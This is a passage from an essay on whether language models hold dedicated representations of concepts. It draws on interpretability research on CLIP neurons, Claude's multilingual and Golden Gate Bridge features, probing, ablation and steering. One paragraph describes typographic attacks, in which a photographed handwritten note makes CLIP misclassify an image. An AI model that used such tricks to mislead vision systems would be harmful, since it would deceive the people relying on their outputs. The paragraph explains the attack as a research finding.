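| "der" (redder) | 0.99 | "rawn" (redrawn) | 0.96 |

"Redder" is the only word here that describes a colour. The Red Sox are a baseball team, and the other words just begin with the same letters. Further down, both lists include "emption", which completes "redemption". Both features seem to help finish words and names that start with "red" more than they help continue a passage about something red.

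Each feature is active on at most one token in 10,000. This low rate is not evidence that a feature responds to the colour rather than to the letters "red", because those letters are also rare as a separate token.

The scores measure only a feature's direct effect on the output. The "Sox" feature comes from just before GPT-2's second layer, so nearly all of the model's processing happens after it, and later layers could use it to detect that a passage is about the colour. The lists are therefore good evidence that the two features' labels are misleading, but no evidence that GPT-2 lacks a component for the colour elsewhere.

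A transformer's design also makes some false alarms hard to avoid. Each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so when GPT-2 processes "red" in "reduced", its activity can't depend on "uced". If either the colour or a longer word could follow the earlier text, even a component that represents the colour might reasonably become partly active.

### One word, several ideas

The opposite problem arises when one word has several meanings. A company in the red owes money. A red politician is a socialist in much of the world and a Republican in the United States. Red wine and red hair are named for their colour, but the wine is often closer to purple and the hair to orange. A component that responded identically in all these cases would be responding to the word rather than its meaning.

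*Are Concepts Different from Words?*, a course page from Bau Lab, treats concepts as invariants, structures that stay the same when the language or phrasing changes. But invariance alone doesn't separate the different ideas that a word like "red" can express, since a component could respond to the colour in every language and also to every mention of debt.

Transformers can separate a word's meanings through attention. The embedding of "red" is the same in every sentence, but attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, change the activity at that position. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. If "water" and "mud" appear earlier in the text, attention can move the model's activity towards the river meaning. Similarly, "The company is in the" could move the activity at "red" away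 from the colour meaning. By the middle layers, the same token can have quite different activity in two sentences.

### One representation for many manifestations

Beckmann and Queloz use invariance to argue that language models can have what they call conceptual understanding. This is the most basic of their three kinds of understanding, below grasping facts and grasping the principles behind facts. Their argument has four main premises:

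1. To understand something is to grasp how its various aspects connect.
2. A concept contributes to this by connecting the many manifestations of one thing or property.
3. A system makes those connections if a single internal representation responds to all the manifestations and the system uses it.
4. Language models contain such representations.

It follows that language models have something that works like conceptual understanding, although it may differ from ours in other ways.

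Premise 1 has wide support among philosophers who study understanding. Someone persuaded by Searle's Chinese room could still object that a rulebook might connect "rouge" to "vermilion" without anyone understanding either word. Invariance alone doesn't answer this objection, and Beckmann and Queloz's appeal to standards acquired in training depends on the disputed theories of content discussed earlier.

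Premise 2 is easier to accept. Anyone who can't tell that "the shade of fresh blood" and "the colour of a stop sign" describe similar colours is missing something important about red. But a concept must also distinguish different things, so Beckmann and Queloz also require specificity. They add that what the strength of a response means can depend on the feature. For a property that comes in degrees, such as redness, a stronger response may mean that the thing is redder. For a particular bridge, it more plausibly reflects how strongly the text suggests the bridge. An invariant red feature could therefore respond more weakly to brick than to a fire engine.

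The word "single" makes premise 3 stronger than the argument needs. Suppose a model has one feature for red in English, another for red in French and a third for red in drawings, and later layers treat all three the same way. The model would still connect the manifestations of red. One shared representation may be enough for conceptual understanding, but premises 1 and 2 don't make it necessary.

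For premise 4, Beckmann and Queloz first argue that training rewards shared representations. A model may encounter the Golden Gate Bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as an orange bridge, or under its name in hundreds of languages, and the same facts help predict the text each time. Suppose it encounters 20 descriptions of the bridge and learns 10 facts about it. Connecting every description to every fact would take 200 links. Connecting all the descriptions to one feature, and that feature to all the facts, would take only 30.

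Keeping track of the differences between languages also helps a model predict text. The next token after a French sentence is usually French, so a model that represented only the meaning would predict badly. Training should therefore produce both shared and language-specific components, and only experiments can show how much is shared.

### Spiders and handwritten labels

An early case came from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP's individual neurons by looking at the pictures that activated each one most and generating artificial images to activate it as strongly as possible. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, images of the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, both in costume and in comic-book drawings.

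OpenAI compared this neuron to the human Halle Berry neuron. The two are similar, since no simple visual pattern connects a photograph of a spider with the printed word. But a picture of Berry and her printed name refer to the same person, whereas spiders and Spider-Man are different things that share a name and some imagery. The neuron clearly responds to more than a single string or shape, but a concept of a spider should distinguish the animal from the superhero.

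CLIP also had a neuron for finance that responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Making this neuron fire could cause CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed using written text to mislead it. Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked. An attacker needed only a pen and paper, because a photograph of handwritten text could often make CLIP give the wrong answer.

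These typographic attacks expose a risk of invariance. The written word "red" and a red patch both refer to the colour, and a neuron that responds to both represents them as two forms of one idea. But a green apple with a note reading "red" on it is still green, so a system also needs to represent which form it has received to describe the apple correctly. People are somewhat prone to this confusion too, since they name the ink colour more slowly when the word "red" is printed in green. They usually get it right because they know that they are reading a word.

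Some of CLIP's abilities had no obvious corresponding neuron. It could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. The researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, and the ability didn't seem to break down into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected the information lay along a direction or in a more complicated pattern. This counts against the view that every concept needs a dedicated neuron, but each concept could still have a dedicated direction.

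### The same bridge in six languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is such a direction. Anthropic showed it responding to text about the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and to a photograph. Templeton and colleagues report that features generalised to images even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text. The connection between text and images therefore probably came from Claude rather than from the autoencoder.

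But the photograph and passages are only examples, and they don't show how often the feature misses the bridge in any one language. A feature that detected 95% of English mentions and 40% of Vietnamese ones could produce the same examples. The feature can also recognize the bridge across languages and images while responding to other things, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of its responses don't concern the bridge.

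A landmark is also an easier case than a colour. Speakers of every language can refer to the same bridge, but languages divide colours differently. Hungarian has two common words for red. A red apple is "piros", while red wine is "vörös". A feature that responded to both words in the same way would match the English concept but miss a distinction that Hungarian speakers make.

### How much do languages share?

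Anthropic's researchers measured the overlap more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each language, they drew a graph of the features that influenced the answer and their influence on one another, then removed its less important parts.

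Even among 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the researchers classed as multilingual, only 20 were active in all three languages, and only 10 mattered enough to remain in all three graphs.

They also tested whether features found in English would work in the other languages. In each language, they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with English-derived features for heat, it produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Because the features could replace one another across languages, this is much better evidence of common content than shared activity alone, which could be a coincidence. The synonym features needed about six times their normal strength, however, so the experiment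 shows what they can do more clearly than what they do in ordinary use.

Other features in the graphs were specific to one language. Some tracked whether a quotation had opened in French or in Chinese, and others promoted a word for "large" in a particular language. The researchers could change the language of the answer without changing its meaning by replacing the early features that indicated the language.

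The team measured how common shared features are by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features, and 40 of these are the same, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. They also compared unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

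Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Features near the beginning and end of the model were much more specific to one language, as one would expect if early layers turn tokens into meanings and late layers turn meanings back into tokens. A feature's position is therefore evidence about what it responds to, and GPT-2's "Sox" feature comes from the part of the model where string detectors are most likely. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

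In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* series, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap rises with the length of the text. The model may represent the meaning of a longer passage more fully. But the rise could also be an artefact, because longer texts give features more chances to activate for unrelated reasons.

To separate these explanations, they compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results favour the explanation that context improves the representation. The researchers describe work in this series as preliminary, but if they are right, testing a model with the isolated words "red" and "rouge" would underestimate how much it shares between languages.

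### Is the shared representation just English?

A component shared across languages might still represent an English word. If a model translated "rouge" into "red" and then worked only with "red", its component for red would respond to both words, but only by detecting the English word after translation. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes findings that partly support this possibility. A model trained mainly on English processes Chinese text in a largely English form before answering in Chinese, and does something similar with computer code and mathematics.

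Claude 3.5 Haiku also favours English in some respects. Its multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on words in other languages. Those words rely more on language-specific features. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output. This seems more accurate than saying the model works in English, since the same features respond to text in several languages long before any English word is the likely answer.

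Varying the training data can separate the two possibilities. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines language models trained with different proportions of English. It uses cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that, like sparse autoencoders, break a model's processing into features. Shared representations developed even in models with no English or no dominant language, so sharing can't depend on translating everything into English. As in Anthropic's experiments, late layers contained language-specific features. Changing a small set of these changed the language of the output.

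A shared representation also doesn't guarantee equal performance across languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, point out that models can answer a question in English that requires several facts, yet fail the same question in another language. The model may lack the facts in that language, or it may have them and fail to retrieve them. In the second case, a model could represent red the same way for every language and still reason about it better in English.

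### Two ways to copy a word

Copying lets researchers study words and ideas separately, because a system can repeat a familiar sentence either token by token or by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for both methods in four language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Earlier work had identified attention heads that copy the next token from a passage the model has already processed. Feucht and colleagues asked whether other heads copy whole words.

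Their test used words and names that take several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the string up to "w". For comparison, they ran a version with different tokens in the first half, so the model had nothing to copy. They took the output of one attention head just before the second "w" in the original run, inserted it at the same point in the comparison run, and measured whether "ax" became more likely after "w".

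A head that copied only the next token would promote "w", so one that also promoted "ax", the token after it, was probably copying the whole word. The tests for copying tokens and for copying words identified mostly different heads. The heads that copied whole words also attended to the last token of a word, where models tend to collect information about its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then silenced each group of heads, replacing its activity with its average over ordinary text, while the models copied or transformed lists of ten words. Silencing the heads that copied words made Llama 2 worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but no worse at copying nonsense. Silencing the heads that copied tokens impaired the copying of nonsense but not those other tasks. Llama 2 could still copy ordinary English words when either group was silenced, because the other was enough.

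When Feucht and colleagues silenced 32 of Llama 2's token-copying heads, the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. In one sentence it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Another model rewrote a short computer program in a different form that did the same thing. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition caused by brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

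They also took the activity of word-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt about the word for "child" and inserted it into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Moving the activity of other heads, which help to specify the task, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. So in this task, the model represents the idea and the language at least partly separately.

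The result supports Beckmann and Queloz's premise that models represent meanings across different words. It doesn't support the claim that concepts have dedicated parts, at least among attention heads. The transfer between languages worked best with about 80 heads, and those heads carried whichever word the task required. Since the heads are shared, any component specific to "child" must lie in the pattern of activity they carry.

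The separation was also imperfect. Some heads copied both tokens and words, and the results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models. Heads that copied tokens seemed to help with meaning when each word was a single token, as "red" usually is. Feucht and colleagues add that the representations are probably biased towards English, the main language in the models' training text.

### Eyes in prose, punctuation and code

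Language models also encounter pictures made of text. People draw faces with punctuation, and a format called SVG describes images in code, where a face might be a yellow circle containing two small black ones. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responded to the eyes in both kinds of face and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed any comments that identified the parts of the pictures.

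The word "eye", an "@" in a punctuation face and a line of code for a small circle share no common string. The feature's response also depended on the surrounding drawing. A single "@" didn't activate it, but two did when they followed enough lines to suggest a head. In SVG code, small circles activated it only after a larger circle that formed the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face in the code, the response disappeared, because the model had not yet processed anything that would identify the circles as eyes.

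The feature is therefore invariant across formats but depends on the order of the lines of code, whereas a person looking at the finished drawing would recognise the eyes whatever the order. In a related test on a handmade drawing of a dog, a nose feature responded when the nose came after the eyes in the code, but not when it came before them.

Features in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes responded to the wrong part of a drawing. When the researchers moved the curves of a dog's mouth away from its eyes, a mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. They don't know whether this was because of the collar's shape and colour or its closeness to the eyes. The error is still informative, because a detector for the word "mouth" would not be expected to respond to a collar that only looked like a mouth.

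### One feature or several?

In many of these cases, several features together do what Beckmann and Queloz attribute to a single representation. When Anthropic's researchers described a pregnant patient's symptoms to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model internally represented preeclampsia, a condition involving high blood pressure, although the prompt never named it. Some of the features responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", others to the condition's symptoms, and others to any discussion of it. The researchers treated them all as one group, deciding which features belonged by judging what they had in common.

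Recognising a thing and producing its name may also involve different features. Tarng and colleagues distinguish features that respond to a smile from features that make the word "smile" more likely to come next. Some of the features that promote the word are also active just before the mouth in a drawing. When they tried to change the model's drawings, features that promoted a word generally worked better than features that only responded to the thing. A component that responds to red in every form might therefore influence what a model writes about red less than a component that responds to fewer forms.

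## Is the representation used?

A component might respond to red in every language and every kind of drawing, so that researchers could use it to detect red, and still have no effect on what the model writes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that an internal state can have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, other parts of the system can read the information, and the system uses it. Many machine-learning researchers call a state a representation if it carries information, while many philosophers also require that the system use that information.

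### How much a component reveals about red

Yetman measures information as mutual information:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

*H*(*X*), the entropy of *X*, is the average uncertainty about *X*. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

In an earlier example, 10 of 100 passages concerned red, and a component was active for those 10 and for 10 others about orange. Without knowing whether the component is active, the uncertainty about whether a passage concerns red is 0.47 bits. For the 80 passages where the component is inactive, no uncertainty remains. For the other 20, red and orange are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty across all 100 passages is 0.2 bits, so the component carries 0.27 bits of information about red.

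Suppose another component responds to only 5 of the 10 red passages and to nothing else. It is exclusive to red, but it carries only 0.19 bits of information about whether a passage is red, because 5 of the 95 passages it doesn't respond to are also red. An exclusive component can therefore carry less information about red than an unselective one.

Carrying information about something isn't enough to make a state a representation of it. The formula gives the same result if *X* and *Y* are swapped, so a passage's topic carries as much information about the component as the component does about the topic, yet the topic doesn't represent the component. Baker and colleagues point out that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight.

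Processing an input also can't add information about it. The embeddings of a passage, taken in order, carry at least as much information about whether it concerns red as any later layer does. If carrying information were enough to represent something, the model would represent red before processing the passage. Similarly, signals leaving the retina contain information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can readily use that information.

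Other parts of a system may not use the information that a linear probe can extract, though researchers often treat such information as readable. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many parts of its nervous system may carry information about the dots' movement. Researchers credit a visual area called MT with representing the direction partly because altering activity there changes the monkey's decisions.

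### Two lists of conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform a given task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

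Yetman's four conditions are information, exploitability, behaviour and role. His information condition is nearly identical to Harding's, and his behaviour and role conditions overlap with Harding's second. Exploitability requires that the system could make its behaviour depend on what the state is supposed to be about. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit its information about the streets.

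Harding ties each representation to a task, and Yetman thinks this explains too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, not just along one route. Yetman would likewise expect a representation of red to help a model wherever red matters. On Harding's account, a state that only helped the model complete "a ripe tomato is" could still represent red for that task.

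Harding also explains how to test her criteria. To test whether a model's activity carries information about a property, researchers train a probe to predict the property from that activity. If the probe's average error on new examples is low enough, the activity must carry at least a certain amount of information about the property. To test whether the model uses this information, they make the activity less informative about the property while changing its other information as little as possible. They then check whether the model's output gets worse in the expected way.

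Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", performance may get worse, but this isn't evidence that the model was using information about number. Similarly, successfully removing information about red should make the model's predictions of a ripe tomato's colour uncertain. If the model starts writing ungrammatical sentences instead, the researchers have probably damaged something else.

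To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct a model's internal activity and check whether the output improves. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could shift the relevant activity towards the pattern for a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, this supports the explanation that it had misrepresented the word.

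### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. For example, a traveller with an accurate map will get lost if they consistently read it with north and south reversed, while a driver who stays on the highways will be fine with a map that is wrong about all the other roads.

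These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but not that something could be a representation without being able to misrepresent, since even the driver's map is wrong about most of the city. Dropping that requirement also leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, because a component that responds to tomatoes and carrots might satisfy Yetman's conditions for both "red" and "red or orange". Yetman deliberately leaves open how models' representations get their contents.

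Harding's test doesn't determine what a representation's content is either, because researchers have to specify the property and the task in advance. If the task is naming colours, moving the activity for a carrot away from red may improve the answer, which suggests that the activity misrepresented the carrot's colour. If the task is separating warm colours from cool ones, the same activity may need no correction.

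*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes. The paper's conditions concern beliefs in particular, and its accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's information criterion.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show why identifying an error can be difficult. Suppose a network usually recognises whether two objects are the same but wrongly classifies one pair as identical. Researchers could describe it as following a simple rule with occasional mistakes, or as perfectly following a more complicated rule that includes the exception. The complicated rule fits the network's behaviour better, but only the simple rule allows for misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple rule might explain more if it predicts better, or if the larger system treats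 the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

### Should exclusivity be required?

Neither list requires a component to respond to only one thing. Harding explicitly allows one vehicle to carry several contents, so she wants researchers to check that removing one leaves the others intact.

The earlier two-neuron example shows how this can work. Red had the pattern (1, 1) and opera had (1, −1), so when both occurred, the total was (2, 0). Subtracting red's pattern changes both neurons but removes only red, leaving opera's pattern, (1, −1).

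To test whether a model uses its representation of red, researchers need a way to change that representation without changing everything else. If every change to red altered orange to the same extent, they couldn't tell which of the two the model was using, and there might be no definite answer. Requiring contents to be separable is more reasonable than requiring dedicated components, because separability lets a system use one content without the other.

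Some theories do favor something closer to exclusivity. In one that Baker and colleagues describe, the best representation for a task contains all the information the task needs and nothing else. But a state can fall short of this ideal and still be a representation. The benefits of separation are also uncertain. Baker and colleagues cite work by Montero and colleagues, who found that separating independent properties more completely didn't necessarily help networks handle new combinations of them.

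### The same idea in different thoughts

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that reasoning requires the same constituent to recur in different thoughts. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, give their example:

1. Turtles are slower than rabbits.
2. Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
3. Therefore, turtles are slower than Ferraris.

The conclusion follows only if "rabbits" means the same thing in both premises. If the second premise were about hares, the conclusion wouldn't follow, however similar hares and rabbits are. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a system that reasons this way must treat the rabbits in both thoughts as the same, not just similar. Likewise, someone who concludes from "the light is red" and "red means stop" that they should stop has to recognise the same red in both.

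A neural network's activity for a word changes with the context, but two different patterns of activity can still be instances of one type, just as two different handwritten letters can both be an "a". Lovering and Pavlick therefore look for a single procedure that assigns every instance of a concept to the same category. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accepted that a neural network could "implement a classical architecture", meaning one that operates on symbols.

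The argument gives the exclusivity claim only limited support. A system that reasons about red must recognise it across thoughts and distinguish it from orange where the difference matters. But the process that distinguishes them can read several components together. Reasoning therefore requires a constituent that the system can identify reliably, but this need not be a component that responds only to red.

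### Four tests on made-up classes

Lovering and Pavlick based four tests on Fodor's later theory of concepts. They generated pictures from eight simple concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two kinds of outline (clean and fuzzy). Choosing one of each gave 18 classes with invented names. For example, a "dax" had ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. Each class had 1,000 training pictures.

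The researchers tested five vision models. Three had already learned from other images, one from a large labelled collection called ImageNet and two as parts of different versions of CLIP. They did not train these further. The other two models started with random values and learned from the new pictures. For every model, they trained one linear classifier to name a picture's class from the model's output, and others to detect the simple concepts.

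The first test asked whether the right features of a picture determined its label. Matched pictures had the same background settings, such as the position and size of the shapes, but differed in one simple concept. The models labelled about 98% correctly. In a harder version, colour was a misleading clue: 99% of the training pictures of a dax might be red, for example. When the researchers broke this link in new pictures, the pretrained models still scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. (People who saw three examples of each class found the original task harder. Their most common answer was correct 63% of the time, partly because clean and fuzzy outlines looked alike.)

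The second test checked whether a concept recurred in different combinations. For example, a detector that had learned layouts from pictures of ovals had to recognise the same layouts in pictures of rectangles. Detectors trained on only one class per concept were right about 75% of the time on unfamiliar classes. Those trained on 15 classes did better on the other three. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires this kind of recurrence.

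For the third test, the researchers removed one group of concepts from the models' activity and checked whether the others remained. They used iterative nullspace projection, which finds a direction that separates the concepts and sets the activity along it to zero. After they removed layout, a layout detector should have performed at chance, while the shape and outline detectors should have kept working. The models largely passed, but when the detectors were trained on few classes, removing one group sometimes damaged another.

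The fourth test checked whether the labels depended on these concepts. A "dax" and a "slup" differ only in layout, while a "dax" and a "blick" differ in shape. Removing layout should therefore stop a model from telling a dax from a slup, but not from telling a dax from a blick. All five models failed this test, because their labels still reflected the removed concept far more accurately than chance. Repeating the removal eventually damaged the labels, but for every concept, not just the removed one.

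Lovering and Pavlick suggest several explanations, one of which is that the classifier that named the classes may have relied on a different part of the activity from the detectors. Suppose a model records layout along two directions at right angles, and the detectors use one while the classifier uses the other. Removing the direction the detectors use would stop them from working without affecting the labels.

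A model may also have a separate representation of "horizontal oval", in addition to those of "horizontal" and "oval". The labelling classifier could then use the combined representation and ignore the simple ones. This resembles the features for coloured shapes in sparse autoencoders, except that here the combination would be in the model itself.

The models might also recognise the simple concepts in early layers and combine them later. When the researchers examined individual layers, most of the models did recognise simple concepts before whole classes, and the overall error rates were close to what this explanation predicts. But the errors on simple concepts and the errors on classes mostly occurred on different pictures. If a model mistook an oval for a rectangle, the class label often didn't reflect that mistake until the final layer. This mismatch wasn't conclusive, because two classifiers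 that lack the information they need may guess differently.

The removal method may also be at fault. It removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and the main results used only its first step, which removes one direction. The researchers also applied it only to each model's final output, so it couldn't show how earlier layers used the concepts.

The most important limitation is that the researchers trained the labelling classifier themselves. The failure shows that this classifier didn't depend on the direction they removed, but it gives little evidence about whether the model's own layers use "oval" to compute anything. The successful tests for recurrence and separate removal have a similar limitation, because they show what information is available, not what the model does with it. The tests also used vision models, and the pretrained ones dated from 2021 or earlier,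 so the results don't settle how current language models work.

### Finding the direction that a network uses

A later experiment shows how a network can use a concept without dedicating a neuron to it. Geiger and colleagues describe a task in which a network takes two pairs of objects as input and classifies whether the same relation holds within each pair. The correct answer for a pair of circles and a pair of squares is "yes", because the objects match within each pair, while the answer for a circle and a square followed by two triangles is "no".

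One way to solve the task is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and others (2024) looked for these intermediate results in a trained network. They couldn't find groups of neurons that served as these results, but they found directions that did after rotating the axes of a layer.

Researchers can test such a direction with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, then replace its activity along the direction with the activity from another input. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". Replacing the activity along the direction for the second pair with the activity from a matching pair should change the answer to "yes". If it does, the direction carries the result of the comparison and the network uses it, even if every neuron involved also does other things.

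But researchers must limit which mathematical transformations they use to redescribe a network's activity. If they allow any transformation, they may find many representations without learning much about how the network works. Rotations are a fairly limited kind of transformation, because they keep all the information and only change the axes used to describe it.

Another example is a language model trained on the board game Othello. Yetman reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues gave it only lists of moves, and it learned to continue them with legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read whether each square was empty or held one of the player's or opponent's pieces. When they changed the model's internal activity so that it represented a piece as belonging to the other side, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

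Nanda and colleagues also found that the model didn't always use its representation of the board. Late in a game, it often worked out its next move before computing the board state, probably because almost every empty square was a legal move by then. A model can therefore depend on a representation for only part of a task.

Most of these experiments test one kind of behaviour at a time. But a representation of red could help a model complete a sentence about tomatoes without being available when the model reports what it is representing or answers a different question. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied representations that a model can both report and reuse.

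### What steering the bridge feature proves

In the best-known attempt to change a language model's behaviour through a single feature, Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural activation while Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions. Claude mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and identified itself as the bridge. When they raised a feature for brain science and asked Claude which science was the most interesting, its answer changed from physics to neuroscience.

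Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four of his conditions. The results are good evidence that the features can affect what the model writes in ways that match their labels. A feature that only correlated with the bridge and had no influence on later layers wouldn't have this effect.

Steering is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. Suppose the direction for the bridge overlaps by 0.1 with a direction for tourist attractions. At a strength of 1, the bridge feature adds only 0.1 to the reading for tourist attractions, but at a strength of 10 it adds 1, as much as a real mention of a tourist attraction would. Strong steering can therefore bring in ideas that the feature hardly affects in normal use.

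Making a model write about the bridge by raising a feature also doesn't show that the feature responds only to the bridge. A feature's effect on the model's output can differ from what normally activates it. For example, a feature that promoted the word "red" could make a model write about red things even if the feature was never active when the model read about them.

Steering also doesn't show that Claude needs the feature to write about the bridge. Researchers would have to remove the feature to show that. Both kinds of evidence exist for a brain region called the fusiform face area. Baker and colleagues note that electrically stimulating the area makes people see face-like images, while damage to it can impair face recognition without affecting other visual abilities. The effect of damage is much better evidence that the brain normally depends on the area to recognise faces.

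### Do selective units matter more?

If exclusive components were especially important, removing the most selective ones should do the most damage. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

selectivity = (*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*),

where *m* is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *o* is its average activity for all the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8.

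They then silenced units and measured how much the classifiers' accuracy fell. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted the size of the drop. Networks that performed better on new images tended to depend less on any single direction.

Later that year, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed part of this result in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Silencing one unit had little effect on overall accuracy, and the unit's selectivity didn't predict that effect well. But silencing a unit could greatly reduce accuracy for particular classes, and selectivity predicted those reductions well.

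The two results are compatible because an average can hide a large local effect. Suppose a classifier recognises 1,000 equally common classes, each with 80% accuracy. If silencing a unit makes it miss every image of one class, its overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.92%. Likewise, anyone who removes a component for red from a language model should test the model on questions about red, because a general test of prediction would contain too few of them to show the effect.

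A selective unit can matter for its class even if the network would have done as well without selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with an added reward or penalty for selectivity. Reducing selectivity improved one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

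That is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective neurons. It is much weaker evidence about directions, because a penalty on selective neurons can lead a network to spread a concept over several neurons, as with red and opera.

### When another component takes over

An ablation can also miss a component that the model normally uses. Suppose component A raises the score for "red" by 3 after "a ripe tomato is", and component B adds the same 3 only when A is inactive. Removing A alone doesn't change the score because B replaces its contribution. Removing B alone has no effect either, since it was already inactive. Researchers who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both would lower the score by 3.

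Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup components like this in GPT-2 in 2022. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally copied the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little did much of the copying instead, and the model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole attention layers and called it the Hydra effect.

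Some training methods directly encourage this kind of redundancy. Dropout, for example, randomly silences units during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in models trained without dropout.

Yetman compares the problem to a house that catches fire from burning grease just as lightning strikes it. If either alone would have destroyed the house, preventing the lightning strike wouldn't have saved it, but that doesn't mean the lightning played no part. Nobody can rerun the fire, but researchers can run a language model on the same text repeatedly, removing one component, then the other, then both.

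Testing components in groups is practical when researchers already have a few candidates. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to test. A more direct approach is to remove the component under study while keeping later components at their original activity. In the example above, removing A while holding B at zero would show that A had been adding 3 to the score for "red".

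Removing a component and letting the rest of the model react therefore tests whether the model can do without it, not whether the model normally uses it. The exclusivity claim has a related problem if A and B both respond to red, because neither would be necessary for using the concept. A model could lose its most selective component for red and still reason about the colour.

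## Can relations between concepts do the work instead?

If a model can lose its most selective component for red and still reason about the colour, what makes the rest of its activity about red? One answer is that an internal state means red because of its relations to other states. Similarly, a button can be the queen in a game of chess, whatever it looks like, as long as the players move it as a queen. The relations between states would reflect that red is a colour, that it is closer to orange than to blue, that it is the colour of blood, and that nothing can be red and green all over.

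### Meaning as a role in thought

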